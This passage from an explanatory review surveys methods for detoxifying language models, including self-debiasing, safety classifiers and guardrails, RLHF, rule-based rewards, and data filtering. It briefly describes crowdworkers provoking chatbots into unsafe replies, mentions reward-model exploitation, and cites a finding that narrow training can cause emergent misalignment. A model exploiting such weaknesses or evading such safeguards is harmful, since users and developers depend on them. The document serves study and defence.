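They first tested self-diagnosis. The program shows the model a text, asks whether it contains, for example, "a threat", and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word:

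$$p(\text{threat} \mid x) = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

The researchers tried this with six attributes from Perspective, including toxicity, profanity and identity attacks. GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, agreed with Perspective's labels an average of 72.7% of the time across the six. The largest T5, with 11 billion, reached 87.3%, while the smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance. These figures probably overstate performance on ordinary text, because each test set contained only the 10,000 texts that Perspective rated most likely to have the attribute and the 10,000 it rated least likely. The method also depended on format, and almost all the models performed much worse without the words "Question:" and "Answer:".

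Self-diagnosis can only reject text after the model has written it. Self-debiasing uses the same knowledge during generation. The program runs the model twice, once on the prompt $x$ alone and once with a template in front of it such as "The following text contains a threat". The template makes threatening words more likely. For each possible next word $w$, the program calculates the difference:

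$$\Delta(w) = p(w \mid x) - p(w \mid \text{template} + x)$$

If Δ is negative, the program multiplies the word's weight, $p(w \mid x)$, by $e^{\lambda\Delta}$, where λ sets the strength of the reduction. Otherwise, it leaves the weight unchanged. The program then rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

Suppose a model can choose among only three words, an insult and two harmless ones, and λ is 10.

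| Word | Normal probability | With template | Δ | New weight | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.20 × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.074 | 0.084 |
| First harmless word | 0.50 | 0.45 | +0.05 | 0.50 | 0.572 |
| Second harmless word | 0.30 | 0.25 | +0.05 | 0.30 | 0.343 |

The insult becomes less than half as likely. With λ = 100 it would almost disappear, but the researchers never multiplied a word's probability by less than 0.01 in their experiments. That minimum would leave the insult at about 0.25%.

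Because Δ is a difference, not a ratio, a low λ has little effect on rare words. If the template quadrupled an insult's probability from 0.001 to 0.004, λ = 10 would reduce its weight by only 3%, and λ = 100 by 26%. A high λ suppresses more of these words, but it also penalises harmless words that become more likely after the template.

Schick and colleagues give two main reasons for prompting for toxic text in order to avoid it, instead of simply asking for text without threats. Language models at the time often handled "not" badly, though this is much less of a problem with current ones. And people rarely introduce a text as "not racist" unless it has something to do with racism, so the instruction itself would shift the text toward that subject. Their approach can also easily target several attributes at once, by using the lowest Δ that any of the descriptions gives for a word.

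They tested GPT2-XL on 1,225 prompts that had led all of Gehman and colleagues' untreated models to produce highly toxic text. The table shows how often the output had an unwanted attribute according to Perspective, averaged over the six attributes. The last column is the model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which shows how much the method harms the model's predictions of ordinary text.

| Setting | Unwanted output | Perplexity |
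|---|---|---|
| No self-debiasing | 39.4% | 17.5 |
| λ = 10 | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| λ = 50 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| λ = 100 | 17.6% | 21.4 |

At λ = 10, self-debiasing removed about a quarter of the unwanted output with almost no increase in perplexity. At λ = 100 it removed more than half, but perplexity rose by 22%. A blocklist reduced the average to 27.2% and DAPT reduced it to 32.8%, whereas DAPT had done better than the blocklist in Gehman and colleagues' experiment. DAPT may have done worse this time because the researchers used only 10,000 documents for it. Adding self-debiasing at λ = 10 improved both methods, so it evidently removes some unwanted text that they don't.

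Weng objected that the evaluation relied solely on Perspective. The current version of the paper also reports human ratings of continuations for 100 of the prompts, with and without self-debiasing at λ = 100. Averaged over the six attributes, the rate of unwanted content fell from 43.8% to 19.7% according to Perspective and from 25.2% to 12.7% according to the human raters. People found unwanted content a little over half as often as Perspective did, but the relative drop was similar, at 50% for people and 55% for Perspective. This makes the improvement more credible than the absolute numbers. The raters also found the steered text slightly more fluent and coherent, despite its higher perplexity. Human ratings agreed less well with the automatic scores in the study by Welbl and colleagues.

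Perspective does not measure gender bias and other stereotypes, so the self-debiasing paper tests for them separately with pairs of sentences that differ mainly in the group they mention, such as fat or thin people. A model without the stereotypes would prefer the more stereotypical sentence half the time. Self-debiasing reduced the share for RoBERTa, another pretrained model, from 65.5% to 58.8% overall and from 58.4% to 54.2% on the pairs about gender. On the pairs about sexual orientation, the share rose from 64.3% to 67.9%. The researchers suspect it rose because both sentences in a pair can be discriminatory, in which case the template makes both more likely.

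Weng's other objections still apply. The method sometimes suppresses harmless words, and it can't correct a bias that the model does not associate with the description. An average may also hide harm to particular groups, as *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* showed for other steering methods.

### What access a developer needs

These methods require different levels of access to the model. DAPT and control tokens change its parameters, and PPLM changes its hidden states, so only someone who has the model itself can use them. Blocklists, vocabulary shifting, GeDi, DExperts and self-debiasing need only the next-token scores or probabilities.

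Liu and colleagues showed that DExperts can work with only some of a model's token probabilities. For Ada, a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's service gave them probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. Reweighting those 100 reduced the toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111, about as low as on GPT-2. The two helper models were versions of GPT-2, so the researchers did not have to train GPT-3.

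The helpers also needed little data. DExperts reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi when its helpers were trained on about 650 toxic comments and a similar amount of non-toxic text, which took about three minutes on one graphics processor. A developer with a different definition of toxicity could therefore collect a few hundred examples and train new helpers without changing the main model. A customer who receives only finished text from a chatbot can't use any of these methods during generation and has to rely on the company that runs the model or check the text afterwards.

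## Safer training and safeguards around the chatbot

A chatbot's developer can also check users' messages and the bot's replies. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) tested the design that Weng's post ends with. They started from BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, pretrained on Reddit discussions and fine-tuned on friendlier conversations between crowdworkers.

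If a safety classifier flags the user's message or the bot's draft reply, the bot either gives a fixed answer that begins "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say" or changes the subject to one of 1,087 harmless topics. When one user made fun of old people, the bot suggested talking about the singer Gary Numan.

The researchers paid crowdworkers to chat with various bots and provoke them into unsafe replies. Open questions about sensitive topics worked better than swearing, which classifiers caught easily. Workers also succeeded more often later in a conversation, probably because they had found the bot's weaknesses. The resulting 5,784 conversations provided training data for a better classifier and 180 test conversations, in which three people judged each bot's next reply. Other people compared ordinary conversations with two bots and chose the bot they would rather talk to at length.

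| System | Acceptable replies under attack | Preferred to plain BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BlenderBot | 55.0% | – |
| Control of gendered words | 55.6% | 50% |
| Topic classifier | 73.3% | 37% |
| Safe replies learned in training | 78.3% | 49% |
| Safety classifier | 87.2% | 45% |
| Safety classifier trained on attacks | 94.4% | 47% |
| The same, plus topic classifier | 96.6% | 51% |

Only the 37% in the last column differs significantly from an even split, so most of the safeguards had no clear effect on how engaging the bot was. The classifier trained on attacks rarely interrupted harmless conversations, changing the subject in 0.3% of replies, compared with 2.6% for the earlier safety classifier.

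The 94.4% probably overstates how well this classifier would resist a determined user. The test conversations came from attacks on six other systems, including plain BlenderBot and the earlier classifier, so nobody had looked for the new classifier's weaknesses. The new classifier still let some bad replies through. For example, when asked about its least favourite country, the bot said that it lived in the US and hated it there.

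The topic classifier looks for politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex or relationships. It was trained on Reddit forums about these subjects. Its F1 score was 88% for politics but only 45% for sexual content and relationships. The safety classifier flagged only about 10% of the messages in the sensitive-topic test, so the two classifiers mostly catch different things. The topic classifier changed the subject in 8% of ordinary replies, which may be why people liked it less. The researchers could not explain why this disadvantage disappeared when they combined the topic classifier with a safety classifier.

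To control gendered words, Xu and colleagues labelled each training reply by whether it contained female words, male words, both or neither, then set the label to "neither" when the bot was in use. On Reddit conversations, the share of replies with male words fell from 10.4% to 4.4%, and the share that a safety classifier flagged fell from 10.0% to 5.3%. The method made almost no difference under attack, and because it relies on a fixed list of words, it can't detect a stereotype that uses none of them.

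Developers now call such input and output filters guardrails. *Position: Building Guardrails for Large Language Models Requires Systematic Design* describes them as "a core safeguarding technology".

### Teaching a model to answer abuse

A separate classifier needs extra computing power, and anyone who downloads an open model can leave it out. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried to make the model itself safer, first by filtering its pretraining data. In tests on smaller models with 400 million parameters, removing examples with flagged messages left 70% of the data and reduced the share of flagged replies from 15.9% to 5.8%. Removing every author whose comments the classifier flagged more than 12% of the time left only 30% of the data but reduced the share only to 11.1%, apparently because many people who are usually inoffensive write an offensive comment now and then.

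Weng's warning that a model trained on filtered data may not be able to respond properly to abuse, because such language is missing from its training data, comes from this paper. Xu and colleagues noticed that their models often copied the user's words. They also cite studies suggesting that people abuse the chatbot without provocation in about one in ten conversations. They did not run the attack test on their filtered models, so the warning rests on a plausible argument, not a direct measurement.

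The "baked-in" method keeps the abusive message in the training data and replaces the answer. In one Reddit exchange, someone asks whether it is acceptable to hate everyone, and the other person answers with more hate. Filtering would delete the whole exchange, while the baked-in method keeps the question and trains the model to respond by offering to talk about something else.

This worked, but the right amount of training was hard to find. A small model pretrained this way gave almost no flagged replies, but it changed the subject far too often. Ordinary fine-tuning then raised the share of flagged replies to 13.2%. The share fell to 0.2% only when the researchers added many safe-reply examples to the fine-tuning data. The larger model in the table changed the subject in 53% of its replies to Reddit discussions, though almost never in friendly conversations. A version that learned the fixed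 apology instead was significantly less engaging than plain BlenderBot.

### What detoxification costs

Welbl and colleagues measured more fully the side effects of filtering, using a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They removed web pages above a chosen Perspective score from its training data, and the strictest cut-off left 22% of the pages. They also tried an output filter, which generates up to four continuations and stops at the first one that a separate classifier rates as very safe. If none qualifies, it uses the least toxic by score. The table shows the toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts.

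| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Strictest data filter | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Output filter | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Both filters | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Both filters and PPLM | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Compared with Gehman and colleagues' best result, the combination reduced toxicity probability 17-fold on non-toxic prompts and 6-fold on toxic ones. Human raters agreed that the methods reduced toxicity overall, but they disagreed with Perspective about the texts it still scored above 0.75. As Welbl and colleagues strengthened the detoxification, these texts' average Perspective score stayed around 0.85 while their average human score fell almost to zero. When a model writes little toxic text, most of the texts a classifier flags are likely to be false positives. Of the strictly filtered model's texts that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the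 word "gay".

Strict data filtering also made the model worse at predicting text. Its loss per token, the average of the −log p terms in the pretraining formula, rose from 2.37 to 2.66, which is about the loss of an unfiltered model less than a third its size. The loss rose by 7% on the least toxic pages and by 34% on the most toxic ones. A classifier built on the filtered model's hidden states was also slightly worse at recognising toxicity, with an F1 of 0.73 instead of 0.78. This gives Weng's warning some support, though the filtered model still wrote much less toxic text after toxic prompts than the original did.

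The loss increased unevenly across groups. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but afterwards it was worse on the sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. African-American English already had a higher loss than white-aligned English, 5.53 against 4.77, and filtering widened the gap. These results fit the explanation in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that detoxification methods pick up accidental correlations in toxicity datasets.

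Output filtering seems gentler, since it raised the loss by only 0.09 to 0.13 for every group. But Welbl and colleagues proved that this measure can miss severe bias. If a filter accepts any given text with a probability of at least ε, it can't raise the loss per token on a text of n tokens by more than

$$-\frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

If a filter rejected 99 of every 100 drafts about female actors, the loss for 100-token drafts would rise by at most 4.6/100, or 0.046, even though the chatbot would hardly ever mention these women.

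### Training on human preferences

RLHF trains a model on people's judgements of whole answers, and toxicity is only one of the faults they may consider. The best-known early example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written to about 13,000 prompts. Next, people ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores answers. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, this training minimises

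$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the score, and σ converts the difference between the two scores into the probability that people prefer $y_w$. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, this probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13.

In the last step, reinforcement learning trained the language model to produce answers with higher scores from the reward model. A penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model made it harder to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

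The researchers also tested InstructGPT on RealToxicityPrompts. When they told both models to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared, and when they asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3. This is probably because the people ranking answers during training put helpfulness to the user first, which made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

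Developers who want a model to refuse some instructions have to reward refusals too. Human rankings can do this, but they may also teach unintended habits. For example, some annotators preferred answers that gave users at risk of self-harm a US hotline number, which is little help in other countries.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues, including Weng, proposed a more explicit method in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). Developers first decide which requests the model should fulfil, which it should refuse briefly, and which call for a sympathetic refusal. They then write simple statements about possible answers, such as "contains an apology" or "judges the user". A language model estimates how likely each statement is to be true of an answer, and the results adjust the reward:

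$$R(x,y) = R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the estimate for statement $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight. For a dangerous request, the rules treat a short, polite refusal as best, a refusal with a lecture as worse, and dangerous instructions as unacceptable. The researchers fitted the weights on artificial answers so that the total reward would rank them in this order. For instance, if the dangerous answer scored 5 for helpfulness and the polite refusal scored 1, the rules would have to favour the refusal by more than 4 points.

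Mu and colleagues tested how well their method avoided both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. Its combined F1 score was 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety rankings. A developer can also change a rule without collecting new rankings. But the method works best for behaviour that short statements can describe, and mistakes or biases in the model that checks those statements can pass into the reward.

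Preference training hasn't removed toxicity from small open models. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (Zhang, Jiang and Zou, 2026) tested four instruction-tuned models from 2024, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on prompts from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups. Many of these statements are hateful without using slurs. Perspective rated 34% to 40% of the models' responses as toxic. The test was designed to provoke toxic responses, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

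The same models were good at recognising toxic statements, so Zhang and colleagues had each model rewrite its own toxic sentences and then trained it to prefer the rewritten versions. The share of toxic responses fell from 39.5% to 20.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 33.7% to 8.0% for the smallest model. The training and test prompts both came from ToxiGen, so the improvement may be smaller on other kinds of text.

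### Filtering, keeping or rewriting toxic data

If recognising toxicity helps a model avoid it, removing toxic text from pretraining could make later detoxification harder. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by pretraining models with 1 billion parameters. They kept the amount of cleaned web text fixed and added increasing amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, so that 4chan's share of the data ranged from 0% to 25%.

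Their hypothesis concerns how a model represents concepts. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's hidden states. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap, and pushing the model away from toxicity may also disturb something unrelated. Li and colleagues measured the overlap for a concept with direction $v_i$ as

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

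Each direction has length 1, so the value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, patterns that were rare in the data had a high overlap, which fell as the researchers added more examples of them.

The larger models gave some support to this idea. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on different parts of each model to detect toxic text. On average, these were slightly more accurate for the model with 25% 4chan data than for the one with none, and more of them were highly accurate. They then steered the models by shifting the hidden states in 30 of these parts away from toxicity during generation. Without steering, toxicity rose with the amount of 4chan data. With strong steering, it first fell and then rose, so a moderate amount of toxic data worked best. Li and colleagues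 advise against using as much as 25%.

The result depends on the steering staying in place. A company that runs its own chatbot can ensure this, but anyone who downloads an open model can switch the steering off and use the more toxic model underneath. The experiment added 4chan text without removing any clean text, so the models with more toxic data had more training data overall. This prevents a loss of clean text from lowering their scores, but the extra data, whatever its content, may explain part of the small gain in general ability from adding a moderate amount of 4chan text.

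A direction linked to toxicity may affect more than offensive language. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that when training on narrow tasks, such as writing insecure code, led a model to misbehave on unrelated ones, a "toxic persona" feature played the largest part.

A developer can also rewrite toxic text instead of deleting it. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite a hate-speech dataset while preserving as much of the meaning as possible. The program used a smaller model, trained on the original hate speech, to help identify risky words, and made those words less likely during rewriting. It produced several versions of each text and chose the one with the best average of its scores for low toxicity and similarity to the original.

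The researchers describe this as a way to clean pretraining data, but they tested it by fine-tuning models that others had pretrained on web text. The experiment is therefore closer to DAPT than to Li and colleagues' training from scratch. It can't show whether rewriting the 4chan posts would have worked better than keeping them.

On ToxiGen prompts, GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a toxicity probability of 0.54 before fine-tuning and 0.18 afterwards. The paper's headline drop from 0.42 to 0.18 compares the new method with the best earlier ones, not with the untreated model. Rewriting with a prompt alone lowered the probability only to 0.48, so most of the improvement came from the extra control over word choice. On three models with about 7 billion parameters, the new method lowered the probability from 0.59–0.79 to 0.13–0.16.

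Shao and colleagues used the same classifier, Detoxify, to choose the rewritten texts and to grade the finished models, which may make the method look better than it is. The models' writing also became less varied and less natural. The proportion of distinct word pairs in GPT2-XL's output fell by about half, and the perplexity of Llama 2's text rose from 7.5 to 18.4. Some of the fall in toxicity may therefore come from this narrower output, and the researchers did not use human raters to check.
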